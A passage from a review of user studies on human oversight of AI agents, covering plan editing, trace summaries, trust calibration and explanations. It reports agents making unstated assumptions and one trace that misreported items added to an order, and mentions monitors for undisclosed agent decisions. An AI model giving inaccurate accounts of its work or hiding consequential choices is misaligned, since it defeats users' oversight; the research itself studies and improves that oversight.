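Three of the six plans had a known flaw. In one task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan has two main steps, logging in and conducting the transactions, with the purchase and the sale as sub-steps of the second. The plan reads well, but the agent turns each main step into exactly one action, so it logs in, buys the euros and stops. Splitting the second step in two fixes this, and the tutorial had explained the rule of one action per main step.

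He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5. A plan rated 1 leaves out part of the task. A 2 covers the task but combines two actions in one step, as the currency plan does. A 3 contains a step that would lead to the wrong action, a 4 has missing or wrong details, and a 5 has everything the agent needs. They judged the results by comparing the agent's actions with a reference sequence. Their strict score requires an exact match, while execution accuracy allows harmless extra actions, such as a second flight search.

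They also gave a general trust questionnaire and asked a yes-or-no question at each stage: did the participant trust the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome? Comparing the answers with the ratings gives what they call calibrated trust, for the plan (p) and the execution (e):

$$CT_p = \mathbb{I}(\text{trust}=\text{yes},\ \text{plan quality}=5) + \mathbb{I}(\text{trust}=\text{no},\ \text{plan quality}<5)$$

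$$CT_e = \mathbb{I}(\text{trust}=\text{yes},\ \text{execution correct}) + \mathbb{I}(\text{trust}=\text{no},\ \text{execution wrong})$$

Each 𝕀 is 1 when both conditions in its brackets hold and 0 otherwise, so a participant scores 1 for trusting something good or distrusting something bad.

### When edits helped and when they did harm

The table gives plan quality before and after editing, and the share of runs with a correct result. Plan quality has two "after" figures, one for the group that edited only the plan and one for the group that edited both the plan and the steps.

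| Task | Plan quality, before | After edits | Correct: no involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
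| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped with the currency trades, which nobody could complete without it, but only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit that plan got both trades done. Editing didn't raise the quality of the other flawed plans, and it significantly lowered the quality of one of them, the repair plan, and of all three good plans. The alarm task suffered most, because the agent would have got it right 95% of the time with the unedited plan.

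Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting steps may have caused some of the damage, since the sub-steps hold details that the agent needs, and some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. But He and colleagues don't link the damage to particular kinds of edit.

Checking the steps significantly improved accuracy in only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When people could check its actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, so most runs still failed. Averaged over all six tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

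Simple arithmetic explains how people can fix real errors and leave the average where it was. Let p be the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong, f the share of those that users fix, and h the share of right outputs that users spoil. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p f - (1-p)h$$

For the alarms, the error rate p was 0.05. The fall from 95% to 75% means that the harm rate h was at least 21%, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. The harm rate matters more as agents improve, because users see more correct outputs that they could spoil. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and users fix half of its errors, they still lower overall accuracy if they spoil more than about 5.6% of its correct outputs.

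### Why involvement didn't calibrate trust

Calibrated trust in the plan averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would score 0.50, as would a person guessing at random, on average.

The figures for individual tasks show that people were much closer to trusting everything. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, participants distrusted both flawed and good plans about 13% of the time. Treating these as detection and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of roughly zero, meaning that people could not tell flawed plans from good ones by reading them. Letting them edit the plans could therefore hardly have helped much.

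He and colleagues think the plans were too plausible because they had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The interface probably contributed too. The flaw in the currency plan lies in how the agent converts a step into an action, and users couldn't see that conversion while editing. By the time they saw the agent skip a trade, they could no longer change the plan. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step during planning.

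Seeing the run did help. Among participants with no involvement, only 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the execution, in which the second trade never happened. The rest still trusted it. Calibrated trust in the execution averaged about 0.65 in all four groups. Being able to check the steps made no significant difference to it, and didn't change scores on the trust questionnaire either. Involvement mainly made people less confident and the work more demanding.

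The trust question asks about the outcome, but CT_p scores the answer against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan lacks a step to look up the full card number. He and colleagues say this prevents correct execution, yet they score 78% of the fully automatic runs as correct. A participant who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome, but CT_p counts the trust as misplaced. CT_p also counts trust in the plan for the trip to Japan as well placed, although 94% of the automatic runs failed. The experiment also can't separate the effects of flaws from those of risk, because the three flawed plans were for the three tasks that a pilot group had rated as riskier.

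The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared. Even with a plan rated 5, it failed about a third of the time, and in nearly half of those failures it couldn't produce a valid action. Current models would fail far less often, so the accuracy figures and the benefit of checking each step may not carry over. A better model might handle two trades in one step, or fill in a detail that the user had deleted, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm of editing. Users' failure to spot flawed plans depends less on the model, since it concerns how people read text. Newer models presumably make fewer planning mistakes but write plans that are at least as plausible.

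### Effort, control and risk

Editing a plan by hand is tedious, and several systems let the user ask a model to do it. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ways of asking for these edits. Their system, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four agents, which handle code, mathematics, web search and common sense, and the arrows show where each subtask's results go next. In the basic version, users could edit boxes and arrows by hand, or comment on the whole plan and have GPT-4o rewrite it. The advanced version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan and split or merge boxes by hand or automatically.

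Thirteen people at an industry research lab each worked on eight plans that could contain errors, four with the basic tools and four with the advanced ones. They got the right answer 71.2% of the time (37 of 52) with the basic tools and 63.5% (33 of 52) with the advanced ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the expectation that more ways of editing would produce better results. The finished plans scored 2.90 and 2.81 out of 3, respectively, for containing the essential steps. Nearly all of them looked complete, yet around a third led to a wrong answer, which suggests that scoring a corrected plan by its text misses much of what determines whether the answer is right.

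Users chose between the tools by weighing effort, control and the risk that the model would break something. Manual edits gave them the most control but took the most effort. Rewriting the whole plan was easy but felt like "rolling a dice". Many preferred automatic splitting and merging as a compromise, at least for changes to the plan's structure.

A separate experiment without users suggests that the users may have misjudged the risk. The AMBIPOM team took 200 good plans, damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 test cases, and gave a model instructions for undoing the damage. Because the team knew the original plans, they could measure harm directly by checking what share of the boxes outside the damaged area stayed unchanged. Rewriting only the selected part left all of these boxes unchanged by design, while rewriting the whole plan left 97% to 100% unchanged, depending on the kind of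 damage.

Partial rewriting, the safer-looking method, did worse when the team ran the repaired plans on mathematical problems. Plans rewritten as a whole gave the right answer 84% of the time, and plans rewritten in part only 55%. For partial rewrites, the model had seen only the selected part, and showing it the rest of the plan raised the figure to 66%. An edit can evidently leave the rest of a plan unchanged and still produce a part that doesn't fit. However, the instructions for whole-plan rewriting named the exact boxes to change, and a vaguer request from a person might well have been riskier.

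The AMBIPOM team also noticed that participants checked less carefully as their sessions went on. They examined intermediate results early in a session but later accepted plausible ones, and they also came to trust the automatic edits more. The visits lasted from 70 to 171 minutes, so fatigue is a likely cause of the decline in checking. The team observed this decline while watching participants and didn't report how often they checked over time.

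### PISTA and the claim of calibrated trust

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent whose work users can check in small pieces. PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows what it did and why, with the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

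Sixteen people used PISTA for one financial task and, for another, a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work creates the conditions for calibrated trust, because users form their opinion of the agent from evidence as it accumulates.

Testing this requires a measure like CT_e, which compares trust with correctness, and Sabouri and colleagues didn't collect one. Their questionnaire covered topics such as helpfulness, control and understanding, so the evidence about trust comes from interviews, in which participants said they trusted PISTA more. Yet they met about the same share of the task requirements with PISTA (53%) as with the other agent (50%). Calibration may have got worse, or it may have improved if people learned which steps to trust, and the data can't show which happened. One participant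 said that trusting PISTA meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which could be a sensible way to save effort or the beginning of over-reliance.

The evidence that PISTA improved understanding is stronger. When asked to explain what the agent had done, participants made 4.38 relevant points on average with PISTA and 2.94 without, a statistically significant difference. Some of this difference may reflect recall, because PISTA had shown them explanations and formulas. Participants also wrote shorter prompts to correct the agent, averaging 13 words with PISTA and 28 without.

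Participants found 2.12 issues per session with PISTA, including some that the tool pointed out, and 1.75 without it. Like the DiLLS study, this one had no answer key to check these figures against. The difference is also too small to support the claim that people caught errors they would have missed in a final review. Some participants described such cases, so the claim may be true.

### Correct answers labelled as AI output

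None of these user studies cleanly measures needless correction. One way to measure it is to show people work known to be right and count how many change it. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, set up an experiment that could do this, though they set it up to study a different question.

The participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, watched seven short videos of everyday actions and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer presented as coming from an AI model. About half saw only text. The rest also saw an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in the video. In each format, some participants received answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a control group received the benchmark's correct answers, also labeled as AI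 answers. In a later round, the researchers deliberately added errors to the AI-generated answers.

If the benchmark is right, any change a control participant makes to the content of the graph is a false alarm that damages a correct record. The share of control participants who make such changes estimates h, the harm rate. The label keeps the controls in the same frame of mind as everyone else, because people who knew they had the official answer would have had no reason to check it.

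Sixteen of the 28 people with graphs changed or deleted something in them. Chiatti and colleagues pool the 15 who had AI-generated answers with the 13 who had correct ones. Even if all 15 made edits, at least one person must have altered a correct graph, and as many as 13 could have. The experiment therefore shows that needless correction happened but gives almost no indication of how common it was, though breaking down the existing logs by group could settle that. Some people may also have made edits out of curiosity, since nothing depended on them.

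After each answer, participants rated their trust and said whether, on a similar future task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. They chose to verify in 59% of the 392 trials. They declined full delegation in 79% of the trials with high trust ratings, which is good evidence that trust and intended reliance differ. Participants with the graph were more willing to delegate, though the estimate is extremely uncertain, and there was no sign that the graph made delegation match trust more closely.

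These were stated intentions. For future work, Chiatti and colleagues propose collecting the "delegation traces" of the title, which would log which parts of a task a person hands over, what checking they do, and whether they take back control after a problem. Such logs would record actual reliance, and researchers could use them with known correct answers to determine whether each intervention helped.

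Fifty-six of the 87 people who opened the study platform finished. Participation was unpaid, so people who dislike checking an AI's answers had little reason to stay. Those who stayed were probably more patient than ordinary users, so their preference for verification may be stronger than is typical. Dropout could also bias the comparison between formats if more people left because of the graph than because of the text.

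### Scoring the work that people and agents do together

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension in which an agent suggests one action at a time and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, take over for a few steps and hand control back. The paper measures the success rate, how many steps the user and the agent each took, how often the user intervened, and the share of tasks in which the agent took the final step of a successful run.

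| On 27 web tasks | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |

With GPT-4o, the person took about 15% of the steps, and the pair scored six points higher than the person alone, a difference of fewer than two tasks out of 27. People did worse with the weaker model, which scored only 4% by itself, than they did without it. This kind of harm is easy to miss in a study that compares the pair only with the agent alone.

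Counting steps also understates the person's effort, because someone has to watch the agent's six steps to know when to take the seventh. And since actions go ahead after five seconds, we can't tell from the log whether the user checked a suggestion or didn't read it. Because the agent took the last step in 52% of tasks, Huq and colleagues conclude that it drove about half of the successes. But the last step may be trivial, and this measure ignores a person's correction in the middle of a run, even if the task would have failed without it. The users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well and presumably knew what its mistakes looked like.

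*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) scores the product and the process separately. A person and an agent work together in a shared workspace to plan a trip, analyse a table of data, or write the related-work section of a paper. Either can act or send a message at any time. The delivery rate is the share of sessions that produce a result within a step limit, and task performance is the quality of those results. At the end, the person rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

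Another score, initiative entropy, measures how evenly the two sides lead. A language model marks the messages that direct the work or establish a shared understanding. If pᵢ is the share of those messages sent by party i, and there are two parties,

$$H_{\text{init}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the score is 0 if either side never takes the initiative. An even split gives 1, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. The formula gives the same score whichever side sends the 90%, so it can't separate a helpful agent that takes charge from a helpless one that needs constant instructions. Related-work writing had the lowest score with real users, 0.63, and also the lowest satisfaction, 3.06. The sessions themselves showed why: users often had to direct the agent step by step.

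Shao and colleagues ran the same kind of agent, built on GPT-4o, with simulated and real users. Another copy of GPT-4o played the simulated user and had some private information about that user's goals. The real users were 99 people, who completed 150 sessions.

| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate, travel planning | 73.5% | 100% |
| Delivery rate, related work | 97.0% | 100% |
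| Delivery rate, data analysis | 89.1% | 100% |
| Sessions with communication failures | 80% | 65% |
| Sessions where the agent lost track of the task or the collaboration | 47% | 40% |
| Sessions where the agent overlooked limits of its tools or workspace | 13% | 28% |

In simulation, whether the collaborative agent beats the fully autonomous one depends on how the score treats sessions that delivered nothing. Task performance excludes them, and by that measure the collaborative agent did better in all three tasks. If they count as zero, it does worse in two, scoring 0.49 against 0.52 for travel and 0.39 against 0.40 for data analysis. Real users made sure the work got finished, so undelivered results were no longer a problem. They also preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of travel sessions, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections, though they were judging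 work they had helped to produce.

In other respects, the results with simulated users were close to those with real ones. Detailed error types ranked similarly, with a correlation of 0.80, and an automatic grader gave the related-work sections 0.658 with simulated users and 0.660 with real ones. Simulated users therefore seem useful for finding out how an agent fails. They are less reliable for estimating how often the work gets done, because they don't persist as people do when the agent ignores a message or repeats itself.

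## Checking a finished run: three studies of Magentic-UI

An agent saves its user little time if the user has to watch it work. Many people would rather start a task, do something else and check the result later, but they then come back to a finished answer and a long trace of how the agent got there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people check an agent's work in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants. All the participants worked at a large technology firm, and nearly all had used agents before.

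Magentic-UI's trace lists the steps of the plan, the agent's actions at each step and a summary of each group of actions, alongside browser screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three set tasks at once, which divided their attention. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or send the agent messages, so a wrong result meant that neither the agent nor the person had got it right. Results were wrong in one of nine completed attempts to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, five of ten to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 to answer a question about aquarium tickets.

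### How an assumption slips past the reviewer

A family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, wants to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The question was how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The calculation is short:

$$\text{saving} = 4 \times (\text{one day's tickets}) - (\text{annual passes})$$

The ticket price is the difficult part because it depends on details the question leaves out. The aquarium charged different prices on different days and had separate prices for Washington residents, so the agent had to settle both points to get any number. Six times, it also failed to find the child's price and used an estimate.

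Once an estimate is in the calculation, it looks much like a figure copied from the ticket page. Suppose the agent guesses a child's ticket at $4 below the real price. The saving comes out $16 too low, but someone who rechecks the multiplication and subtraction will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask where the price came from and find that step in the trace. Three of the six people with an estimated price noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the right answer.

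The assumption about residency was harder to see. Visitors claim the resident price by ticking a box on the aquarium's website. The agent left the box unticked, which a list of its actions would not show. Only two participants realised that the agent had treated the family as non-residents. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching the browser at the right moment.

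Other runs suggest that the website's layout determined whether the agent assumed the family lived in Washington. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the same family did live in the state. Nobody could discover this inconsistency from a single run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for automatic monitors that look for consequential decisions like this one that an agent never showed its user, along with the evidence a person would need to check them.

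Participants didn't always correct the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent hadn't taken its aquarium prices from the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway. The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items added to the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

### Standards that change during the task

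Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One would have used the average price, one the highest, and one the weekend price. All three choices are sensible, so the question had no single right answer until the user chose which price to use.

Participants also decided what was good enough after seeing the output. One received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed one was missing, and called the result "probably good enough". In the four-case table of reliance, this counts as accepting a wrong output, but he knew about the fault and didn't think it was worth fixing. Others wanted extra dishes once they saw the menu, or asked for a different format once they saw the file. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring to follow these changes and classed four of the ten tuna lists as acceptable though not strictly correct.

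Their two later studies avoided the problem by using questions with one official answer, mostly from AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web searches. This let them count errors, but the official answers also contain assumptions. For a question about shipping prices, the official answer applies only to parcels that aren't going to a home address, because pricing a home delivery means ticking another box. A user posting a parcel to a friend's house would be right to reject that answer.

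### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants in the first study complained that the trace was long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers therefore designed three summaries, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design was a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
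- The specification had a checklist of requirements the answer must meet, followed by a list of assumptions the agent had made.

Participants imagined they had come back to a completed task and judged whether its answer was correct. They could also reply that there wasn't enough information to confirm it. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one. The original trace was always available.

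| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The order is suggestive, but each design was tested with different questions, so differences in the table may come from the questions as well as the designs. One wrong answer in the specification set claimed that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York offered a class before 7am, which many people would doubt immediately. One wrong answer in the flowchart set was a link to a real page of dog genome data on the wrong website, which few people would find suspicious. The marking also differed between sets. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct judgement for both wrong answers in the citation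 set, but for only one of the two in each of the other sets.

People also spent about a third longer with the specification. They opened the original trace eight times while using it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some said the checklist felt disconnected from what the agent had done, so they went back to the trace. They may have caught some of the errors through this extra reading, in which case a clearer specification could have led them to catch fewer.

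Participants liked the specification best on average, though two of the 12 ranked it last. Eight of them also ranked the designs by how well each would help them check an answer, and they put Magentic-UI's full trace slightly ahead of the specification. The study didn't measure accuracy with the full trace alone, so it can't show whether any summary improved accuracy.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

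People who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." The steps often were logical, but a sound plan is poor evidence of a right answer when most wrong answers also come from sound plans. He, Demartini and Gadiraju had found a similar problem with plans that people read before a run.

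In one flowchart question, the agent had to find Yellowstone hikes that were highly rated on TripAdvisor and recommended by at least three people with children. A participant noticed that the agent never read individual reviews to check whether the writers had children. A flowchart can reveal this kind of error because a box is missing. If the agent had read the reviews but misunderstood them, the flowchart would have looked the same as if it had understood them. Another participant similarly said that flowcharts helped only when the overall approach was wrong.

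The highlighted screenshots had a similar effect. Some people who accepted wrong answers said they could see evidence for every point they would have checked. But the screenshots came only from pages the agent had visited, and an answer can be wrong because of a page it didn't visit. In the third study, one question was which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the official answer has three. The agent's answer would be incomplete even if everything shown about that person were accurate.

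The specification deals with part of this by listing what the agent assumed and what it failed to find. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant preferred the specification because the other designs conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

Related experiments suggest that structured formats are generally more popular than useful. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a language model's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the reasoning. The participants preferred reasoning set out as a plan or as a series of subproblems, but plain step-by-step reasoning better helped them detect and locate the errors. With the preferred formats, they also reported more errors in reasoning that was correct. The comparison isn't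 perfectly even, because for one of the three kinds of question the researchers could plant errors cleanly in only two of the formats.

### The third study: the same errors missed, with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

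They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original interface (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77.1%). The published averages also imply a breakdown, which is more informative than the totals:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
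| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces. The gain of two judgements came entirely from right answers that people no longer rejected, so the result doesn't suggest that the new design helped anyone catch more errors. The study had too few participants to rule out a real benefit or harm.

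Confidence changed more. With the original interface, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than of the right ones (5.05), so rechecking whatever they felt unsure about would have caught some errors. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both (4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones), so feeling unsure was no longer a useful warning.

The study reports these differences as Hedges' g, as Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis did. The full formula includes a factor J that shrinks the gap slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. For two separate groups of judgements, with averages M, a pooled standard deviation s, and sizes n₁ and n₂,

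$$g = J\,\frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{original}}}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}$$

Each condition had 11 wrongly accepted answers. Confidence rose by 1.18 points. Dividing that by the pooled standard deviation, about 1.34, gives 0.88, and multiplying by the small-sample correction J, about 0.96, gives the reported g of 0.85. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

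| Outcome | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in a wrongly accepted answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the claim that people found errors faster is plausible but unproven. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it's probably too narrow because the calculation treats the 22 judgements as independent, although they came from 12 people who used both interfaces. The calculation also compares the wrong answers people accepted in each condition, which could have come from different people or different questions. A rise of a full point on a seven-point scale deserves attention, but somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure.

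The researchers made the ticks, summaries and highlights by hand, following the agent's account even when it was wrong. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the requirement got a green tick. This reasonably imitates software that relies on the agent's account, and it may explain some of the misplaced confidence. Software that checked each requirement independently might avoid these false ticks, while less careful software would add its own mistakes. The study therefore tested how people read such an interface but did not test how well a program could fill it in.

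Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. Many also redid the task themselves in the browser. This would reduce any difference between the interfaces, and several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Making the evidence easier to use

An independent study with automatic annotations got similar results. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 web-agent runs and found that only about three steps in 12 mattered for checking the answer. Their tool uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on, then reopens them live with the same searches and filters. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location on the page and see the right results. By the researchers'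 own labels, about 80% of the pages the tool selected were relevant, and it found 86% of all relevant pages.

Fourteen people each checked eight finished runs, half of which had wrong answers, and had to submit the correct answer for each. Both conditions included the step-by-step trace.

| | Trace and source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| The same, when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
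| Time, when the submitted answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Here the time saved and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for wrong submissions, so some of the increase may be justified. But they noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

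Some redesigned traces do seem to help people find errors. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that 20 people with experience of coding agents understood runs and located errors faster and more accurately with a redesigned trace than with the agent's own terminal display. They answered multiple-choice questions about ten runs, which is easier than deciding without hints whether anything has gone wrong.

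Another approach is to make people examine the plan themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, an experiment with 214 people, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed people short questions about an AI system's plan before they could review the draft it had written. Questions that made them identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort, although users found questions about what would happen if a step changed more helpful. Magentic-UI's new interface instead listed the assumptions, which people could accept without checking. One participant did roughly that, writing that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense and that the results therefore felt correct. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle which method is better, but asking people to identify assumptions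 looks more promising than giving them a list.

### Explanations for answers people can't check

Web searches complicate studies of explanations because participants can ignore the explanation and look up the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to prevent this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem.

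Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a fixed $3 plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly, so accepting every answer would have earned them only half the possible bonus. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which varied what appeared with the answer: nothing, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote these arguments afterwards, without using the trace.

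Their main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formulas for sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) to the published rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
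|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted many more right answers with a reasoning trace than with no explanation. They accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace (54.0%) as with no explanation (54.2%, the highest rate of any condition). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The paper also concludes that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

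The traces and the two-sided arguments produced nearly the same sensitivity, and overall accuracy was about 60% with either. The main difference was in threshold, with people who read the two-sided arguments more willing to reject both right and wrong answers.

The argument for the answer best fits the description of persuasion. People who saw it accepted wrong answers most often, with odds 1.73 times those of people who saw two-sided arguments, a statistically significant difference. The two-sided group was also significantly more accurate than the group with no explanation. Palod and colleagues don't report the same test for traces, though the trace group's accuracy was nearly identical to the two-sided group's. Even the best group scored only 60.5%, when random guessing would have scored 50%.

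False trust also depends on how often the system is wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and the trace group had behaved the same way, its false trust would have been about 7% instead of 42%. The 42% figure therefore can't be applied to a more accurate model. The two acceptance rates are safer to compare, provided that people don't change their behaviour as errors become rarer.

Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the traces recorded the model's reasoning and the arguments were unrelated to it. When participants called a trace helpful, they had accepted the model's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. For traces they called unhelpful, the figures were 36% and 67%. Participants rated helpfulness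 after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

### Reasoning written for the reader

A long trace may also be hard to use because of how the model writes it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solutions into self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it relied on and a partial result. Clicking a step highlighted the earlier ones it depended on. A user who found a mistake in a step could comment on it, and the model would keep the steps before it and rewrite the rest.

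Eighty people checked Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to grade-school math problems. Of these people, 37 saw the structured format and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each person saw two right answers and two wrong ones, and the best-performing quarter earned a bonus.

| | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
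| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers corrected, among people who caught at least one | 36% | 60% |

The improvements in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. The other differences were not, but both measures of performance were worse with the new format.

The last row leaves out people who never caught a wrong answer. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured steps recognised at least one of their two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. If everyone else counts as correcting nothing, people corrected at most 13% of the wrong answers with structured steps and 33% with ordinary reasoning. This gap is worrying, though chance may account for part of it. The model also wrote separate solutions for the two formats, so the mistakes in one set may have been harder to find.

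Palod and colleagues found some benefit from showing a reasoning trace, and Schröppel found none from improving one. These results need not conflict, because Palod and colleagues compared a trace with a bare answer, while both of Schröppel's groups could read the model's reasoning. Like Schröppel's experiment, the Magentic-UI and HANSEL studies compared one display of the evidence with another. Giving people some evidence may well help more than improving the arrangement of evidence they already have.

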